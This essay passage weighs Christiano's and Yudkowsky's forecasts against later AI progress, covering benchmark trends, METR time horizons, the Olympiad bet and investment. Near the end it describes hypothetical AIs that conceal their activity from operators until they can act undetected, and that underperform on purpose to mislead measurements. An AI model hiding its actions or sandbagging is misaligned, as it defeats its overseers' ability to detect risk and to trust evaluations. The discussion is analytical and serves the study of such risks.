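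OpenAI did somewhat better with GPT-4. It used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, as it had done for the loss, and the forecast was close. It plotted the average logarithm of the success rate. A logarithm turns p⁵ into 5 log p, which straightens the bend in the digit example. The method did not work for everything. On a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

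### ARC-AGI and the arrival of reasoning models

Knowledge raises scores on most benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can usually solve the puzzles without special training.

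Scaling alone did very little on this benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Scores rose faster with reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's first, o1, scored between about 20% and 35%, depending on how long it could work. In December 2024, a preview of the next, o3, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when given 172 times as much computation.

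From 5% to 87.5% in a single year looks like a step. There are points in between, though, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April was less extreme, at 41% to 53%. Plotted by date, this is a steep slope. Plotted against the computation used in ordinary training, it is closer to a break, because four years of scaling had moved the score by five points and a new kind of training moved it by tens. (Whether reasoning models count as a large change of design matters for who predicted this better.)

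All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates how sudden the gain was, since every cell of the grid has to be right. But partial credit would be worse, because in many puzzles most of the grid stays the same. A program that merely copied the grid would get most of the cells right without working out the rule, and the smoother metric would show steady progress where there was none.

The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that came out in March 2025. The released o3 scored about 3% on it, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, with small games whose goal the player has to discover without instructions. It penalises players who need more moves than people do. The leading models scored below 1% at its launch. Each new version has started with models near zero, partly because its designers chose puzzles that models at the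 time could not do. This selection makes any later rise look more sudden than it would on a fixed sample of unfamiliar problems.

### Time horizons

A percentage score cannot rise past 100, so it is hard to use for tracking progress over many years. Kwa and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed instead measuring the length of task a model can do. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to each model's results of roughly the form P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty in terms of human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes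 a person two hours.

The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-3 fits this trend almost exactly, with a horizon of about nine seconds, up from about two seconds for GPT-2 fifteen months earlier.

Growth has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, had already found about the same rate, compared with threefold annual growth before 2024. Its author expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a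 sizeable share of computing budgets, but this had not happened by November.

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so we should not simply divide one by the other to get a doubling time of a little over four months. Changing the tasks can change the estimates considerably. When METR (2026) enlarged its original set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR had estimated how long the others would take.

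The test set was also running out of tasks that were hard for the models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that horizons above 16 hours measured on the older task set were unreliable.

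The speed-up is probably real, though some of it may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the leading models made the easier gain between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This cannot explain the later growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

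Reasoning models seem to have steepened this curve without causing a very large jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been faster than before but had involved no very large jumps. The length of well-defined software tasks that models can complete has therefore grown gradually, if a doubling every few months counts as gradual.

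However, the curve averages over many tasks, and on single tasks models often behave as if there were a threshold. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If failures were random slips, as in the digit example, we would expect far fewer tasks on which it always succeeded or always failed.

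METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, because a computer has to be able to score them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

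Yudkowsky could take this gap as a sign that models still lack something that clean tasks do not require. Christiano could answer that messy work is only harder, and that models already do a weaker version of it. A few months of company data cannot settle the disagreement. Extending the benchmark curve cannot settle it either, because the benchmark leaves out the tasks on which they would differ.

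## What Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted, and what happened

In their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano each say roughly where they thought AI was going, and that somebody check three years later. Predictions they both endorsed would not count for either of them. They did some of this, but they also argued about how to do it. Most of their forecasts were improvised, and they set proper terms and odds for only one.

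### The Olympiad bet

That forecast was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high school students get two days to solve six hard problems. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limits. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth.

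Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to fail to win gold, but Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. They bet credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit, if it didn't.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. A commenter on Christiano's post later wrote that the prediction market on the bet had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Neither model solved the sixth problem, so Christiano was right that solving the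 hardest problem would be a higher bar than gold.

Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had been working on automated theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The result would therefore provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, which was what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

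The result was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had allowed for this kind of luck, since an AI needed only one favourable year out of four.

But he had not expected the winners to be language models. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 results, he said he had mainly worried about a specialised theorem prover in an easy year. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that need an improvised approach. He added that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The one problem the winning models failed was a hard combinatorics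 problem. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that the company had used general methods and no tools.

Christiano prefers to forecast by extending trends, and by 2025 there was a trend that would have given him a better forecast than his intuition did. IMO contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem. David White, a mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, noted that METR's time-horizon curve implied AI would manage tasks of that length at about that time. The curve is for software tasks, so the match may be partly a coincidence, and nobody had drawn the curve in 2021.

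### More layers or a new design?

Christiano expected that scaling, perhaps with a new training objective, would fix GPT-3's apparent lack of understanding, while Yudkowsky thought this would take a big architectural innovation. GPT-4, a much more capable model of the same family, supported Christiano's prediction. In an interview after its release, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-4 was in some ways "a bit beyond" where he had expected the approach to go.

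Reasoning models are harder to score. In 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to classify a list of design changes, including "internal stochastic actions" trained with reinforcement. In such a network, some steps of the computation would be random choices, and training would strengthen the choices that led to good results. Yudkowsky said this sounded like a large change, though he was not certain he was picturing it correctly.

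Neither man compared this proposal with reasoning models, which did not exist then, so the comparison here is an inference. A reasoning model produces its working one token at a time, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Reinforcement learning then makes the sequences that ended in a correct answer more likely. This is quite close to what Christiano described, except that the choices are tokens the model writes and reads back rather than events inside the network, so the design of its layers doesn't have to change.

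Yudkowsky could therefore correctly say that the large change he expected has happened. Christiano could also correctly say that nobody had to change the architecture, and that rewarding correct answers instead of predicting the next word is just the sort of new training objective he had in mind.

Christiano had a better test than sorting changes into large and small. He asked whether new designs would only keep models on the old trend, perhaps with ten or a hundred times less computation, or would scale much better than the old ones. He said a big break in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. ARC-AGI scores look like such a break, because scaling had barely raised them before reasoning models arrived. METR's time horizons show no comparable jump, but METR plots them by date, so they aren't a good test of how performance changes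 with model size. Yudkowsky deserves some credit here, though less than if GPT-4 had been a disappointment.

Christiano also said he expected GPT-5 to be able to "foom" if asked, but only slowly. Fooming means improving oneself, without human help, to far beyond human ability. Nobody has shown that the actual GPT-5 could do this at any speed, though Christiano may have been imagining a much larger model than the one OpenAI called GPT-5. The claim is also nearly impossible to test because, as he pointed out, nobody would build a self-improving AI that was too slow to be useful.

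### Could shallow training do research?

Yudkowsky made his boldest forecast in an argument with Ngo, who thought that gradient descent could make an AI good at research without giving it much general intelligence. Ngo said that, if so, it would be odd for the AI to overtake a weak human thinker and then get stuck before reaching Einstein, because the two people's brains are so alike. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected it would get stuck below the weak human thinker. Ngo called this a strong prediction, though Yudkowsky said he had not thought much about the question before.

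In mathematics, AI is now far past that point. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, in remarks reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Claude proved the hypothesis sixteen months later. A mathematician steered the search, but a weak human thinker could not have produced the proof with any amount of steering.

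Yudkowsky could reply that his forecast was about training that produces *little* general intelligence, and that the newest models have acquired more of it. This would save the forecast, but it would also mean that at least part of the core had arrived through a series of commercial products, each somewhat better than the last, as Christiano predicted.

Yudkowsky's stronger possible reply is that proving theorems may not be the kind of science he meant, because a computer can check every step and so a model can practise on an enormous scale. His examples of real invention were nanotechnology and the first hand axe, which was made by somebody who had never seen one. Models also still do worse on messy work than on clean tasks. But to make this reply, he would have to say which kinds of research a weak human thinker can do and current models cannot, and after the Riemann proof it is hard to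 think of many.

Yudkowsky has done better with another forecast, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a task to beating the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had between chess and Go. In mathematics, Google's system reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 with extra time, two companies reached gold in 2025, and the Riemann proof followed in 2026. But Christiano had also said that such transitions would take years, not the decades that chess and Go programs had needed to get from strong amateur to world champion. Yudkowsky worried at the time that when a trend continued as he had predicted, Christiano would say that he too had been extending it.

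### Money

Christiano also expected investment in AI to keep growing, while on Yudkowsky's view AI could stay a fairly small industry until somebody found the missing part.

Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to suspect, weakly, that Christiano was right. Spending of $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence, and he guessed it was about twenty times as likely if Christiano was right than if he was. Christiano thought one company might spend slightly less than $100 billion on one model. His estimate of roughly $10 trillion covered everything needed to reach transformative AI, including chip factories, data centres and research across many firms.

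Yudkowsky later listed things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano replied, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that he did not expect that either until after humanity had faced the main danger from AI.

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres. That is ten times Yudkowsky's first threshold of $50 billion. But it was a plan, and data centres that train models also serve paying customers, so the total is not the price of one AGI project. Companies seldom say what a single model costs, so on the strictest reading it is unclear whether anyone has crossed the threshold. If a project includes the computers that OpenAI builds for itself, the planned spending is well above it.

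Christiano also said that low overall growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he himself was forecasting a rise to "absurd levels quite fast". Growth has not been low. This supports Christiano's view more than it counts against Yudkowsky's, which allowed AI to stay small but did not require it.

Another of Christiano's warning signs has partly come true. He said he would begin to think he was in Yudkowsky's world if there were big mismatches between what AI looked technically able to do and what it actually did, though he added that this idea would need a lot of work to make precise. The gap Naam found between time horizons based on benchmarks and those for work inside OpenAI and Google is a mismatch of this kind. But Christiano was describing an AI that looks brilliant and adds hardly any value, and current models add a good deal.

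### The four-year doubling

Christiano's best-known forecast is that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it doubles in any one-year period. According to Astral Codex Ten, output was doubling about every 25 years at the time, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

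Yudkowsky, by contrast, mainly expected economic growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulators and slow-moving institutions would keep weaker AI from changing much.

Nothing that has happened so far can settle this, but Christiano also listed things he thought would not happen before the four-year doubling. One was automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. AI has come close to this and may already have done it, since a modest experiment from 2020 is a well-defined task within the time horizons of the best public models. Meanwhile, world output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years.

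Christiano allowed that such things could happen at the beginning of the four-year doubling, so an automated researcher in 2026 is compatible with his forecast if output doubles by about 2030. But if output grows by only 3% in the first of the four years, it has to grow by about 25% in each of the other three. If it grows by 3% in each of the first two, it has to grow by about 37% in each of the last two, which is not very gradual.

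The four-year doubling could still come well after automated researchers arrive. Christiano would then be right about growth but wrong about the order. Ordinary growth in 2026 is unsurprising on his view. When he offered Yudkowsky a bet in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave only a 25% chance to four straight years of growth above 10% before 2045.

Both men agreed that AI would not pass a full Turing test before the doubling. In Christiano's version, the judge would be unusually good at telling people from machines and would get several attempts to learn which questions worked. The 2025 test in which judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human was much easier, since the conversations lasted only a few minutes. If a model passes Christiano's version while the economy is still growing normally, both men will have been wrong.

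### Who claims to have been right

Christiano conceded the Olympiad bet, and he does not appear to have claimed that events since 2021 vindicate him more broadly. Mowshowitz wrote that the outcome was "not super clear cut" because the hardest problem had gone unsolved, and he did not declare Yudkowsky the winner.

Yudkowsky was more willing to count individual results as evidence, whether for or against his own view. In October 2021 he shared a graph that he called "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he saw a report on EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from much less practice than its predecessors. If the report was true, he wrote, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". Christiano disagreed. He accepted that the program might be four times as efficient as the previous best, but he guessed that the field had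 improved twofold the year before and fourfold the year before that. Few people were working on the problem, and it had little commercial value. It would really surprise him if a clever idea from a field with few researchers turned into a big application.

They had the same argument about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky treated it as a shock that people who trust smooth trends had failed to foresee. Christiano pointed to a 2014 graph showing that Go programs had improved at a steady rate for decades, and argued that AlphaGo was only somewhat ahead of that trend. But after working through the numbers, he put its successor, AlphaZero, about ten years ahead of the trend. That is a big jump on a measure that wasn't picked with hindsight, though it happened in a field with little investment, where Christiano's view allows for big jumps.

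Christiano was annoyed by the suggestion that Yudkowsky had the better track record. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky liked, including benchmark scores, wages, robotics and the revenue of language models. Yudkowsky mostly declined. Christiano said that if they agreed about everything that would happen before the end, neither could have a better record than the other.

Yudkowsky answered that he did not claim to know much about that period. He expected some trends to break upwards, but he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be one of them, so he would have had to bet on many trends at once. He also distrusted hindsight, saying that after any sudden event somebody can find a curve on which it was perfectly regular, since "trend lines permit anything".

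This reasonably explains why Yudkowsky made so few bets, but it does not answer Christiano's complaint. If Yudkowsky declines to forecast the years before the threshold, he cannot also count surprises in those years as evidence for his view. Christiano likewise cannot count every year of steady progress as evidence against Yudkowsky, who never said that progress would be jerky throughout.

Yudkowsky argued that steady progress could end in a threshold, and one reason he gave is that a system's behavior can change abruptly even when its abilities change gradually. His example was an AI that wants to act against its operators. It would do nothing while it could hide only 95% of its activity, because it would expect to be caught, but it would act once it could hide everything. After a small increase in its ability to conceal, the operators would see a seemingly harmless system become dangerous.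 Astral Codex Ten describes a related possibility, in which an AI pretends to be less capable than it is while its real abilities grow, so even measurements of its progress would be misleading.

Neither scenario needs a core of generality. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, centrally claims that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. That claim doesn't need a core of generality either, and could be true even if Christiano was right about everything he said of GPT-3. In the interview in which he conceded that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, Yudkowsky said he did not know what GPT-5 would be like, but thought it more likely than not that the world would survive it.
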